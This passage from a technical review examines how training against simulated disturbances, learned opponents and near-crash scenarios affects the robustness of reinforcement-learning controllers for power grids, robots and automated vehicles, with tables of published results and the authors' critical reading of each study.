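Pan and colleagues trained the opponent once, froze it, and then trained the KAIST-agent against it. Solving the max-min problem in full would require training the agent and the opponent in turn, each against the latest version of the other. Pan and colleagues cite evidence from other work that this alternation converges slowly and does not make agents more robust.

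Training against a frozen opponent is easier but gives up the guarantee. If the opponent always cuts line 2 in the example above, training favours policy C, which fails badly when line 1 is cut. The team did not report training a new opponent against the hardened agent, which would have shown whether the agent had developed this kind of weakness.

They also introduced attacks only after the agent could run the grid. It trained for 100 rounds without attacks and then for 100 more with them, because training from random settings under attack proved difficult. This is probably because the grid blacks out whatever an untrained agent does, so the agent learns little about which responses help.

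For comparison, they gave two other sets of agents the same treatment with random cuts, one with every line equally likely and one weighted by load. The table gives the average score with its standard error over three trained agents, and in brackets the average number of steps survived out of 864:

| Opponent in training | Test: no attack | Test: random cuts | Test: weighted random cuts | Test: learned opponent |
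|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 ± 3.4 (738) | −72.1 ± 1.2 (65) | −72.9 ± 5.1 (44) | −76.5 ± 2.6 (46) |
| Random cuts | 42.2 ± 6.9 (746) | −60.2 ± 7.8 (102) | −51.4 ± 0.3 (141) | −85.7 ± 0.8 (24) |
| Weighted random cuts | 44.9 ± 1.1 (776) | −69.3 ± 7.6 (91) | −54.9 ± 5.3 (108) | −82.8 ± 4.5 (39) |
| Learned opponent | **56.3 ± 0.1 (864)** | **−24.1 ± 3.6 (308)** | **−16.3 ± 1.7 (419)** | **−39.0 ± 4.9 (333)** |

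Agents trained against the learned opponent had the best result in every column. Under the learned attack, survival rose from 46 steps (under four hours) to 333 (about 28 hours). They also did better against both kinds of random cuts than agents trained on random cuts.

Training on random line cuts helped much less. Agents trained this way did somewhat better against random cuts, but against the learned opponent they scored lower than agents trained without cuts. The example with policies A and B suggests this is because training on random cuts rewards good average performance and can leave a weakness for a skilled opponent to find.

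Without attacks, the agents trained against the learned opponent had no blackouts, and their score rose by 15 points. This gain is striking because training on disturbances often worsens performance under normal conditions. One possible explanation is that the simulator takes lines out for maintenance and natural hazards even without an opponent, so practice with lost lines also helps when there are no attacks.

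Pan and colleagues do not say whether the unexposed agents also received the second 100 rounds of training, so extra practice could explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because the agents exposed to random cuts had the extra rounds and hardly improved in the test without attacks.

The hardened agents were still far from safe. Under every kind of attack, their average score stayed below zero, the score of an agent that never acts on a grid that isn't attacked. On average, the grid blacked out before the end of the second day. The test also included little that differed in kind from training, since every attack removed a single line.

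### Harder grids and false readings

Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, address the weakness of the frozen opponent differently. They calculate the most damaging simultaneous attack on several power plants for each of many simulated grid states, then train a policy to respond with batteries. The attack therefore changes with the state of the grid and does not depend on one opponent's strategy.

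The contest environments have also become harder. On the 14-substation grid from the first contest, Zetto and colleagues trained an agent that searches through possible future moves, and it survived an average of 98.43% of a four-week run. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tested agents on a much larger grid based on a 118-node network, with more wind and solar power and an opponent that can cut up to three lines at once, one in each region. In week-long runs of 2,017 steps, a standard learned agent lasted 113 steps on average and their own method lasted 435. The best agent, a version of a 2023 contest winner limited to changing connections, lasted 718 steps, or about two and a half days. The task clearly remains hard, but none of these agents was compared with an otherwise identical one trained without line failures,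 so the results don't measure how much that training helps.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, though on a different control problem. It simulates a local distribution network with 123 nodes and 20 solar installations. An agent adjusts batteries, solar inverters and other equipment once an hour to keep voltages within 5% of normal. The attacker falsifies the voltage readings by up to 10% of the normal voltage but does not alter the network itself.

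Chung and Zhang used two attacks, both of which assume the attacker knows the agent's network. The first calculates which small change in the readings would push the agent most strongly toward its worst action, and makes that change in a single step. The second takes 20 smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time and keeping the total change within the same limit. They trained one agent without attacks, one on the single-step attack and one on the multi-step attack. The attacks began after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, once the agent had learned the basics, and then occurred with a probability of one half.

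In the results, a reward closer to zero is better. The brackets give the number of voltage violations over 50 simulated days:

| Training | Test: no attack | Test: single-step attack | Test: multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | −7.11 | −23.34 (3,000) | −19.96 (5,437) |
| Single-step attack | −6.88 | −9.43 (0) | −10.35 (257) |
| Multi-step attack | −6.73 | −9.16 (0) | −8.49 (0) |

Training under attack again helped without harming performance when there was no attack, and the agent trained on the stronger attack had no violations under either one. Training on the weaker attack removed about 95% of the violations that the stronger attack caused, a better transfer than Pan and colleagues found. However, the two attacks are similar, with the same target and maximum size. Chung and Zhang did not test the agents on a broken sensor or a lost line, and because there was only one agent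 of each type, chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

### A shield as an alternative

All these methods try to put robustness into the policy. A *shield* leaves the policy as it is and checks each action just before the system carries it out. In a grid, the shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed its limit:

block action a in state s if max ρ(f(s, a)) > ρ_max.

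Here f is the simulator's prediction of the next state, ρ is the load on each line as a share of its capacity, and ρ_max is the limit. The filter in Google's building trials made a similar check using learned predictions instead of a physics simulator. The check is appealing because it does not depend on which failures were included in training, so it should also work for failures that nobody anticipated.

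Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, argues that hierarchical control with a runtime shield is a better way to achieve safety than more elaborate rewards. The shield blocks any action that would load a line above 98% of its capacity, and the controller does nothing instead. On a 14-substation grid, after a forced line outage, an ordinary learned policy lasted an average of 50 of 200 steps, and a shielded policy lasted 158. A shielded two-level policy that chooses from a short list of safe actions lasted all 200.

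These results are weaker evidence for the shield than they seem. With the shielded policy, the shield blocked about 24 actions per run, yet peak line loading still averaged 114% of capacity. A shield can block an action that would make matters worse, but if the outage itself has overloaded a line, doing nothing will not relieve it. In the most successful combination, the shield intervened only once every four runs, so the two-level policy probably accounts for most of the success. On a larger grid, the ordinary policy survived all 200 steps (less than 17 hours) without a shield.

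Malik did not compare the shield with an agent trained against an opponent, so it is unclear which protects the grid better. The paper still contains a drafting note about charts to be inserted, which is a reason to wait for someone to repeat the results before relying on them.

Shields also have drawbacks. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, point out that they often need an accurate model of the system, that their rules multiply as the grid grows, and that engineers may have to redesign them as the grid changes. A shield that looks one step ahead can also miss an overload that builds up slowly, as Malik acknowledges. An operator can use both methods, with exposure to simulated failures teaching a policy what to propose after a failure and a shield catching some of its bad proposals.

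### On real grids

No controller trained against an opponent is publicly known to run a live transmission grid. In their review, Su and colleagues list the publicly reported uses of reinforcement learning in real energy systems: gas turbines in Dubai, building and data-centre cooling, and coal-fired power plants in China. None of these controls a grid. They advise against using reinforcement learning for core grid dispatch for now, because it may occasionally break a constraint and conventional optimisation gives firmer assurances. They recommend starting with microgrids and buildings, where a mistake does less harm.

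A prototype voltage controller in the control centre of China's Jiangsu power company comes closest to being an exception. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes how it exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes. Evidence for its performance comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the actual grid. The description includes no mention of training against an opponent and leaves unclear whether the program's commands reached the equipment without a person's approval.

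In Europe, the tools closest to the contest's task advise operators. GridOptions, used by the Dutch grid operator TenneT, suggests changes to grid connections a day ahead. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool covers eight substations and has shown that even simple changes could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes a European project, with RTE and TenneT among its partners, that is building assistants for control rooms. Its learned agents run in the same simulator as the contest, and human operators decide whether to adopt their suggestions. One component tries to predict when an agent is about to fail. The project planned to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026.

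## Robots trained with shoves and randomised physics

Unlike grid researchers, who have to stay in simulation, robot researchers can disturb real machines on purpose, since a failure usually means a fall, a dropped cup or a missed target. They often train a policy in simulation, then copy it to a real robot and disturb it there. Robots are therefore a good way to test whether practice against simulated disturbances helps with real ones.

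### How domain randomisation works

*Domain randomisation* means randomly varying a simulator's physical or visual settings during training. Suppose engineers want a four-legged robot to trot. They choose a range for each quantity that they can't measure exactly or that will change in use, such as the robot's mass, the grip of the floor, the strength of the motors and the delay between a command and the movement. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a value from each range and simulates a robot with those values. It may also add errors to the sensor readings and push the robot at random moments. The policy never receives the values, so it has to learn a trot that works across the ranges.

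Training looks for the policy with the best average result over all these variations:

max over θ of E[J(θ, λ)].

Here θ is the policy, λ is the list of values drawn, J is the total reward, and E is the average over the random draws. The max-min objective for power grids used the worst case instead of the average.

In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot in simulation. They varied its mass by up to 20% in either direction and the delay in its control loop from zero to 40 milliseconds. Every 1.2 seconds, they pushed it in a random direction with a force of 130 to 220 newtons. They based the ranges on measurements and the uncertainty in each one, and avoided very wide ranges because randomisation sacrifices some performance for robustness.

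Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, made similar choices for a 1.35-metre boat that steers over floating litter and catches it in a net between its hulls. They moved the simulated centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres, as a shifting load would, varied thruster strength by up to 10% to allow for a draining battery, and added small forces for wind and current. They left the water resistance fixed because they had already measured it and didn't want to give the policy too many situations to learn.

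### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

OpenAI automated the choice of randomisation ranges for a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's Cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) calls the method automatic domain randomisation.

Training begins with no variation, so simulated friction might start at exactly 1.0. In some episodes, the program sets friction to the upper end of its current range and draws every other quantity at random from its own range. After enough of these episodes, it averages the policy's scores. If the average is above a high threshold, the program raises the upper end to, say, 1.05. If the average is below a low threshold, it lowers the upper end. The program adjusts the lower end, and both ends of every other quantity's range, in the same way.

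Jin's problem of finding a useful but harmless level of stress is easier to solve in a simulator, where too much stress damages nothing and the program can reduce it.

OpenAI tested each policy ten times on the real hand. Solving a fully scrambled cube took 43 flips and face turns. A policy trained with manually set ranges completed 1.8 of them on average, while the best policy with automatically set ranges completed 26.8 and solved the cube in two of ten attempts. The better policy had also trained for much longer, on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, so the difference is not due to the wider ranges alone.

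Training has since become much faster, because newer simulators run thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor. Batista and colleagues trained their boat in about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, though on a much easier task. Many newer policies also estimate which conditions they are in, which reduces the main drawback of randomisation.

### Why a robot trained for every floor walks slowly

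A simple example with made-up numbers shows why training on varied floors can make a robot walk more slowly. A robot that stays upright earns one point for each metre per second of speed. A robot that falls earns nothing for speed and loses ten points, and it falls whenever it walks faster than the floor's grip allows. If every training floor allows exactly 1 metre per second, the best policy walks at that speed. If the limit varies evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, the best single speed is 0.8. If it varies between 0.4 and 1.6, the best speed drops to 0.4, because a faster robot loses more points from falls, on average, than it gains from the extra speed.

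On an ordinary floor, the third robot is 60% slower than the first. Its speed of 0.4 metres per second is the best for a robot that can't tell which floor it is on, so more training would not make it faster. The heating controller that trained on many simulated rooms did slightly worse in the original one, possibly for a similar reason.

A robot can walk less cautiously if it can identify the floor. In *RMA* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues first trained a walking policy that received a summary of the hidden values, including friction and payload. They then trained a second network to estimate this summary from the robot's recent movements. For example, if a foot slides further than the command should have moved it, the floor is probably slippery. The real robot used the estimate to adjust within a fraction of a second, so it didn't need one cautious gait for every surface. OpenAI's hand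 also had a memory of recent events, and seems to have learned to adapt similarly without a separate network.

Some robots may not need randomised physics. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2021) trained policies for a four-legged robot called Laikago with and without it. To their surprise, policies trained without it worked on the real robot straight away, although earlier work with the same model of robot had relied on randomisation or on adaptation after training. The team traced much of the difference from these earlier results to other design decisions that affect a policy's robustness. A robot that walks well after randomised training might therefore have walked just as well without randomisation.

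### The same disturbances in simulation and on the water

Batista and colleagues measured how well simulated stress predicts real stress. They gave the boat 15 target points under each of 14 conditions, first in a second simulator with separately written physics and then on the water, for 210 trials in each. A program generated the targets in both places, so mistakes in recognising litter could not affect the comparison. The boat succeeded if it passed within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach. If it missed, it could turn round and try again.

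The table shows seven of the conditions. Effort is the total thruster command per metre of distance to the target.

| Condition | Successes in simulation | Successes on the water | Effort in simulation | Effort on the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Right thruster 50% weaker | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Load 10 cm off centre | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 35.6 | 41.0 |
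| Load, weak thruster and moderate camera error | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| The same three, much stronger | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 57.1 | 54.9 |
| Policy trained without the thrusters' built-in lag | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| The same policy with delayed position readings | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 60.4 | 64.0 |

The simulator was good at predicting which disturbances the boat could handle. Several were far outside the training ranges. In one, a thruster ran at half strength, whereas training had varied it by 10%. In another, a load sat 20 centimetres off centre, whereas training had moved the centre of mass by 5 centimetres. The boat still reached nearly every target, though it often needed more power.

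The simulator was less accurate at predicting how much a disturbance would increase effort. The load 10 centimetres off centre raised effort by 9% in simulation and by 25% on the water, probably because a real load adds drag that the simulator did not fully represent.

The worst failures came from a thruster lag that the randomisation had not covered. A circuit board in the boat limits how quickly the thruster commands can change, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. When Batista and colleagues left this lag out of training, the boat swung from side to side, used about twice as much power and missed four of 15 targets on the water. Varying the strength of a thruster does not prepare a policy for one that responds late. Randomisation can only cover effects that someone has put into the simulator, and an engineer had to find this one by measuring the signals to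 the motors.

Batista and colleagues define the simulation-to-reality gap as

G = (1/n) Σ |Ψ_sim,i − Ψ_real,i|,

where Ψ is any measure of performance, such as effort, and i runs over the n matched trials. The gaps they report equal the difference between the two averages, which can be smaller than this formula gives. If a simulator were one unit too high in half the trials and one unit too low in the others, the formula would give a gap of 1, but the averages would be equal.

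They credit domain randomisation for the successful transfer but did not train a boat without it. Since the policy continuously receives the boat's position and heading, it might correct for a weak thruster or an uneven load without having trained with either.

The gap between simulated and real results can be wider in manipulation. In *EXPERTGEN*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained robot-arm policies in simulation with access to exact object positions, then used them as teachers for policies that see only camera data. They tried several schedules for phasing out the teacher on a banana-lifting task. The resulting policies had similar success rates in simulation but ranged from 55% to 75% on the real arm, so the simulated results alone would have been little help in choosing a schedule.

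### Shifted objects and opened grippers

In robot manipulation, researchers can inject errors that a robot might make itself, such as losing its grip or knocking an object aside. Xu and colleagues opened a simulated robot's gripper at random and pushed its arm sideways, both in training and in testing. Over 1,024 simulated attempts, the random gripper openings changed the success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points on the three tasks tested.

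The pushes lowered success rates much more, even though the policy had trained with them. Success at lifting a banana fell from nearly 100% to 56.6%, and success at pushing a pear to the centre of the table fell by 45 points to 38.7%. The pushes hardly affected drawer opening. A policy that had only imitated demonstrations did far worse when pushed, succeeding 1.9% of the time with the banana and 15.8% with the pear. But that policy lacked both reinforcement learning and practice with pushes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the practice.

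A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to doing so. To teach a robot arm to insert parts into sockets, they recorded a program pulling the parts out and played the recordings backwards. In one set of recordings, they added small random sideways movements as the arm lifted each part. Policies that imitated these recordings succeeded more often at ordinary assembly than those that imitated recordings without the sideways movements. The movements probably helped by showing the policy what to do when a part is slightly out of line.

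The broadest recent test uses LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 42 types of disturbance, 20 of which happen while the robot is working. Reviewers checked that each disturbed task was still possible. The paper tests 17 existing policies, most of them vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Disturbances during the task lowered success rates by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Some policies still reached for the usual spot after someone had moved the object, or tried to grasp an object that was no longer there.

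Most of these results come from testing alone, but one experiment also used disturbances in training. It took π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, and fine-tuned it on disturbed versions of eight tasks, with ten demonstrations per task. The test used the same kinds of disturbance on other tasks:

| Disturbance | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 |
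| Robot's position changed | 78.7 | 91.7 |
| Camera moved | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Object moved | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Destination moved | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| **Average** | **47.9** | **70.1** |

This is transfer to new tasks, but about 70% of the average gain comes from the obstacles. The gain averages less than 9 points across the other four disturbances. The table also doesn't include a version of π0.5 given the same amount of extra training on undisturbed demonstrations, so part of the smaller gains could come from the extra training alone.

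It is harder to tell whether practice carries over to new *kinds* of disturbance, but the benchmark's main results hint that it may not. One version of a model called OpenVLA-OFT had trained on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier benchmark of altered scenes, and another had trained only on the original tasks. On the new benchmark, the first succeeded in 59.2% of tasks altered beforehand and 63.8% of tasks disturbed midway, and the second in 59.3% and 64.3%. Training on the earlier alterations seems not to have helped with the new ones, although the two versions may differ in other ways.

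Disturbances can also be harder to handle in combination. Five policies succeeded at least 69% of the time under each of four disturbances separately, but certain combinations of two or three cut success to between 9% and 13%. The boat handled its combined disturbances much better, perhaps because a weak thruster and an uneven load both push it off course and need the same steering correction. By contrast, a robot arm that has to find an object, grasp it and avoid an obstacle can fail at any of these steps.

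### Recovering without practice

A robot can also recover from disturbances without having trained on them. In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) taught a two-armed robot six tasks, such as putting a wrench in a box, from 50 undisturbed demonstrations per task. During testing, an operator nudged objects or reopened drawers until part of the task visibly failed. Across 20 attempts per task, average success fell from 66.7% without interference to 18.3% with it.

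Zheng and colleagues added a recovery step without changing the policy. The policy repeatedly plans a short sequence of movements, and a sharp difference between a new plan and the previous one is a warning that something has probably gone wrong. The arms then return to the last position where the task was going well, such as just after a successful grasp, and the policy starts again from there. Success under interference rose to 76.7%. It fell to 20.8% when the arms backed up only until the warning cleared, so choosing the right place to restart was essential. The method moves the arms straight back, which is safe only if nothing is in the way.

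Even a brief pause after a disturbance can help. In tests on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing raised the success rates of four policies by 19 to 28 points but lowered that of a fifth policy by 16.

Robots may also learn to recover from unplanned mistakes. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained real robot arms while a person watched and took over when necessary. They introduced deliberate disturbances only after training, in 15 trials per task. One method, HG-Dagger, only imitated the person's demonstrations and corrections. It closed a bin in 14 of 15 ordinary trials, but in only one of 15 when someone moved the bin as the arm approached. The team's own method, SiLRI, also learned from rewards, and it closed the bin in all 15 ordinary trials and 14 of the 15 disturbed ones. When the task was hanging up a decorative knot, moving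 the knot cut SiLRI's successes from 15 to eight, mainly because the gripper failed to close.

In both methods a person could limit the damage, but people are inconsistent about when they step in. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. The timing of more than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings. Their method treats the person's signals as uncertain, and in simulation it improved recovery by 11% to 43% over the comparison methods.

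In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) moved the riskiest part of this learning into a simulated copy of the workstation. An AI agent attempts a task there, diagnoses its own failures and develops corrections, such as setting a fallen cup upright. Real robots then try what the agent has learned, and a person helps if they get stuck. Several rounds of real experience raised average success on four tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. The early policies failed often enough on their own that nobody had to inject failures.

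### The case against adversarial training

The best-known objection to training robots under attack is in the title of a paper by Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. It concerns small changes to what the robot senses. Adversarial training looks for the network that does best when an attacker chooses the worst small change to each input:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

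Here x is an input such as a camera image, y is the correct output, and f_θ is the network. The attacker's change is δ, which can be no larger than ε, and L measures the error.

The formula requires the network to give nearly the same answer for every input within a distance ε of x. This is a problem when similar inputs call for different actions. For example, a robot should steer left around a post slightly right of centre, and right around a post slightly left of centre. If the two images are close enough, a network that has to ignore small changes can't steer correctly in both cases, and may steer between the two directions, toward the post. Less extreme versions of this conflict make the network less accurate even without an attacker.

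Researchers already knew that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. Lechner and colleagues argue, with proofs and an experiment, that this loss matters more for robots than for image classifiers because the errors can have a harmful pattern. They describe *transient* errors, which are brief lapses, *systematic* errors, which consistently bias the robot's behaviour, and *conditional* errors, which appear only under particular conditions. Average accuracy can hide all three. It is also a poor guide to how often a robot errs. If a controller makes ten decisions a second, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 95% means a mistake every two seconds instead of every ten.

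A year later, in the follow-up *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer training methods had solved the problem in autonomous driving, mobile-robot navigation and gesture recognition. The methods helped a little, but the loss of ordinary accuracy was still about ten times as large as the gain in robustness.

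These results are a good reason not to apply adversarial training to a robot's camera images by default. They are much weaker evidence against training with shoves and randomised physics. When someone pushes a walking robot, its correct action changes and it can feel the push, so training doesn't require it to respond the same way to situations that need different actions. Even training on false sensor readings doesn't always worsen performance when there is no attack. Chung and Zhang trained voltage controllers on such readings, and without an attack these did slightly better than the unexposed controller.

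Later work on walking robots is more favourable to training on attacks. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a program to find sequences of small disturbances that make a four-legged robot fall. The program succeeded even against some of the most robust controllers available, which suggests that training with random pushes and random physics had left weaknesses that a deliberate search could find. The team then used the attacks to make the original controller more robust. Like Pan and colleagues' grid agent, the robot could already do its task before this training began.

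Starting from a competent policy does not guarantee a good result, though, as the clearest recent evidence of harm shows. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, disturbed a vision-language-action model on LIBERO by shifting the gripper 4 to 10 centimetres, sliding an object up to 6 centimetres or tipping it over. They excluded anything irreversible, such as knocking an object out of reach. They then tried three ways of fine-tuning the model on recoveries from such errors, and compared them with a method that leaves the model unchanged:

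| Training on injected errors | Success after an injected error (%) | Success without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 93.2 |
| Imitating successful recoveries | 34.2 | 73.0 |
| Imitation weighted by reward | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Learning to prefer successes to failures | 48.3 | 79.0 |
| Separate selector, model unchanged | 69.2 | 94.8 |

All three kinds of fine-tuning made the robot worse at both ordinary tasks and recovering. The recovery data came from a few hundred failures, and training on such a narrow set probably overwrote skills the model needed elsewhere.

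The successful method used the injected errors to train only a small additional network, the selector. Before the robot moves, the model generates a series of images of how the task should look at later stages. After an error, the selector picks one of these images as a goal, and the unchanged model works toward it. This raised success from 56.3% to 74.0% across all four groups of tasks, with 120 disturbed attempts in each. In these tests the robot knew when the error occurred. When it had to detect the error itself, success was 64.4%. On a real arm, the method succeeded in 61.1% of 90 trials with a shifted gripper or object. Generating the images took about three minutes per task, which would be too slow for most practical work.

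π0.5 gained from fine-tuning on disturbed tasks, so updating the main model isn't always harmful. Its training used full demonstrations of disturbed tasks from several sources, including people, whereas Shin and colleagues fine-tuned their model on its own attempts to recover. Good demonstrations may matter more than the number of errors a robot has practised on, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds of data on the same model.

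## Automated vehicles trained on simulated near-crashes

Automated vehicles can't practise collisions in traffic the way a robot arm can practise picking up a dropped cup. Developers therefore stage near-crashes in simulation, where other vehicles cut in, brake hard or run red lights. The simulator has to include dangerous behaviour as well as physics, because randomising friction and mass, as robot researchers do, will not produce a driver who changes lane without looking.

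### How many miles it takes to observe a crash

American drivers have about 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. An equally safe car driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would average one reported crash every 2.4 years and one fatal crash roughly every 420 years.

Kalra and Paddock calculate how far a fleet would have to drive to prove that it is at least this safe. If the chance of a failure in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

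n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

For deaths, F is 1.09 in 100 million, so the fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. For reported crashes, the same formula gives about 1.6 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the hundred cars 400 years.

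Learning from crashes on the road would take even longer than counting them, because a policy needs many examples of each kind of crash. It would also need new examples as it improved, because the mistakes that mattered would change.

### Three ways to produce a dangerous scene

The first way is to alter recorded traffic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training, started with 500 nine-second scenes from a public dataset released by the self-driving company Waymo. They kept the first second of each scene and changed how one other vehicle, the opponent, moved during the remaining eight. A forecasting network proposes 32 paths that the opponent might take and gives each a probability. The program compares these with the last five paths that the learning car took in the same scene, then chooses the opponent's path with the highest score:

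score = P(path) × Σⱼ P(own pathⱼ) × cⱼ.

Here cⱼ is 0 if the two vehicles would not collide and 0.99ᵏ if they would collide at time step k. Later collisions get slightly less weight because forecasts become less certain further ahead.

The first factor keeps the opponent's behaviour plausible. Suppose the five past paths are equally likely, and ignore the small discount for later collisions. A swerve across two lanes has a probability of 0.001 and would hit the car on all five paths, so it scores 0.001. A cut-in has a probability of 0.05 and would hit the car on two of the five paths, so it scores 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the program selects it. As the car learns to avoid cut-ins, its recent paths change and the program finds a different attack. Each new scene takes about three seconds to generate, compared with two to three minutes for the best earlier method.

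Researchers can also train the other road users. One option is a learned opponent like the one that cut power lines in the grid experiments. *RCG* (2025) uses data from real crashes to make such opponents more realistic. Another option is *self-play*, in which other vehicles run copies of the policy being trained. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) describes a variant in which a teacher program proposes hard but solvable scenes.

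The third way is to generate the scene with a *learned world model*, a network trained on recordings to predict what a car's sensors would show next, given what the car does. It can produce camera images of events nobody filmed. Its predictions are likely to be least reliable where recordings are scarcest, which is a serious weakness for simulating near-crashes. The hotel cooling project had a similar problem when a simulator trained on ordinary records wrongly predicted the effect of opening a valve. *RiskStage* (2026) stays closer to the recordings by reconstructing real street scenes in three dimensions and staging dangerous traffic in them.

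### Scenes that a good driver could survive

A plausible scene may still be useless for training. If a car in the next lane swerves into the learner's side with no warning, braking, steering and accelerating all end in a crash and earn the same penalty, so the learner can't tell which action was better. It may instead learn to drive timidly everywhere. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, therefore require that at least one policy could get through each scene safely:

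max over π of J(π, scene) ≥ δ.

Here π is any driving policy, J is its expected total reward, and δ is the lowest reward that counts as safe. Nobody can try every policy, so Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert driver that knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. A scene counts as avoidable if the expert completes at least 85% of the route without a collision.

They then train the scene generator on pairs of opponent paths, one avoidable and one not, to make avoidable paths more likely. This cut the number of unavoidable scenes from 606 to 20 in a sample of about 15,000. The scenes remained as close to a collision as before, with the vehicles an average of about 0.58 seconds from colliding at the most dangerous moment.

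The check is approximate. An expert that knows the future may escape situations where no real driver could react in time, and a driver that follows fixed rules may crash where a more inventive one would not.

### Measuring a rare crash rate with importance weights

Engineers can also use dangerous scenes to measure how safe a finished car is, but the raw crash count would be far too high. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*), Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) corrected for this with a statistical method called importance weighting. They trained the surrounding traffic but not the car under test.

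Most of the simulated traffic imitates drivers in large recorded datasets. At selected moments, the vehicle that poses the greatest danger makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as a cut-in, with a probability set by a neural network. The same shortage of crashes makes this network hard to train, because at most moments nothing the other vehicles do could cause one. *Dense reinforcement learning* keeps in the training data only the moments when the choice of manoeuvre affects the chance of a crash soon afterward, and joins them together as though they had followed one another.

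Feng and colleagues first tested the method on a simpler task, training other vehicles to make the car crash as often as possible. The method removed 99.3% of the time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained on the remaining 0.7% of steps learned to cause more crashes. In theory, removing these steps leaves the average training signal unchanged and reduces its random variation. But the program has to estimate which moments are critical, which it does using the risk of a crash within about a second.

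To estimate the crash rate in natural traffic, Feng and colleagues give each test a weight:

W(x) = P(x)/q(x), and estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ).

Here x is everything that happened in a test, P(x) is its probability in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the hostile traffic. I is 1 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of tests.

Suppose a certain cut-in happens once in 10,000 natural drives and once in ten tests with the hostile traffic. Each test with the cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. In 1,000 tests, the cut-in happens about 100 times. If the car crashes in 20 of them, the raw crash rate is 2%, and the weighted rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. The weighted rate matches the rate in natural traffic, where one drive in 10,000 has the cut-in and a fifth of those end in a crash.

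The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if the hostile traffic sometimes produces every kind of behaviour that causes crashes in natural traffic. If it never produces a certain kind of crash, the simulation has no crashes of that kind to weight, and the estimate comes out too low.

In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests with hostile traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the experiment's precision. Estimating the crash rate in natural traffic to within 30% took about 91,000 tests with hostile traffic instead of 190 million with natural traffic, so the method was about 2,100 times faster.

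The team also tested a real Lincoln running open-source driving software on two closed tracks in Michigan. The vehicles around it were virtual, so collisions caused no damage. The team reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 20 million or more with natural traffic. These track tests produced the paper's largest reported speed-up, around 100,000 times.

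The weights correct for the difference between hostile and natural traffic within the simulation, but not for differences between simulated and real drivers. For the track tests, Feng and colleagues used a simplified model of natural traffic. They varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, leaving out conditions such as bad weather.

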